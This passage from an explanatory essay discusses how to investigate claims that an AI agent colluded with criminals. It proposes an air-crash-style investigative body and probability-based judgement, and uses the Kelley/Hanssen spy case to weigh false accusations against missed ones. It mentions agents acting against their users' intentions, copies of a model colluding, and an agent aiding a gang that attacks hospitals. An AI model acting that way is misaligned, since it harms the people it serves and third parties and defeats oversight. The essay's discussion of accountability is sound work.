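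Governments can demand records and may have intelligence nobody else has. They may also have a quarrel with the company or its home country, and they can keep their evidence secret, as the disputes over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies showed. In the invented case, the government would be judging a claim made by one of its own officials.

METR, one of the groups that examined the Hugging Face attack, wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR also wants investigators to ask whether copies of a model colluded and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests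 that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The narrower inquiry would suit a decision about a suspension, which cannot wait months.

Outside experts can have loyalties too. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes an experiment in which people acting as expert witnesses judged whether testimony was credible. A letter from the defence or the prosecution was enough to bias their judgement towards the side that had supposedly hired them. Telling them to consider the evidence on both sides did not solve the problem. Who appoints and pays investigators therefore matters more than telling them to be fair.

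Air-crash investigation offers a workable model for AI. America's National Transportation Safety Board lets the aircraft's manufacturer help gather facts, because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best, but excludes it from the analysis. The board cannot punish anyone, and the law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. A similar body for AI could have the power to demand logs and run the models. At least three of its investigators could each write down a probability that the claim is true before discussing the case, since averaging separate judgements helped in the experiments. The company could still suspend its agent at once, and governments and courts would decide on any punishment.

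### False accusations and missed cases

A false accusation can also protect the guilty. In the late 1990s the FBI was looking for a Russian spy inside American intelligence and became convinced that he was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. Kelley passed a lie-detector test. When a man working for the FBI came to his door posing as a Russian contact and offered to help him escape, Kelley reported the visit. Investigators took his innocent behaviour as a sign of his skill as a spy. The CIA put him on leave for well over a year, and the FBI questioned members of his family.

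The spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had been selling secrets to Moscow, with breaks, since 1979. The FBI identified him from one authenticated recording of him talking to his contact, after years of suspicious coincidences had failed to expose him. The recording was in a file the FBI bought from a former Russian intelligence officer, and agents who expected to hear Kelley recognised Hanssen's voice.

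A false accusation against an AI system could do similar damage. Investigators might spend months on the agent while the gang continued to attack hospitals by other means. Customers would lose a tool they relied on, and other companies might keep quiet about their own incidents. Criminals could also exploit a low threshold for suspension. If an innocent agent were defending a gang's targets, the gang could fake evidence to get it switched off. In the invented case, investigators would only have to give that evidence a combined ratio of just over 20. Investigators who suspect this should lower the ratio they give to any evidence that is easy to fake.

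A missed case could be worse. If the fault lay in a model's weights, for example, the loss would grow with each new customer. Missed cases are also harder to learn from. People harmed by a false accusation complain and sometimes sue, whereas victims of an undiscovered partnership may never learn that it existed. Officials who judge their record by the complaints they receive will therefore tend to become too cautious to act. They could correct for this by recording every accusation, the probability they gave it and what later emerged, and by re-examining a random sample of dismissed cases. After some years, investigators would have a better basis for their starting odds than a guess of 1 to 1,000.
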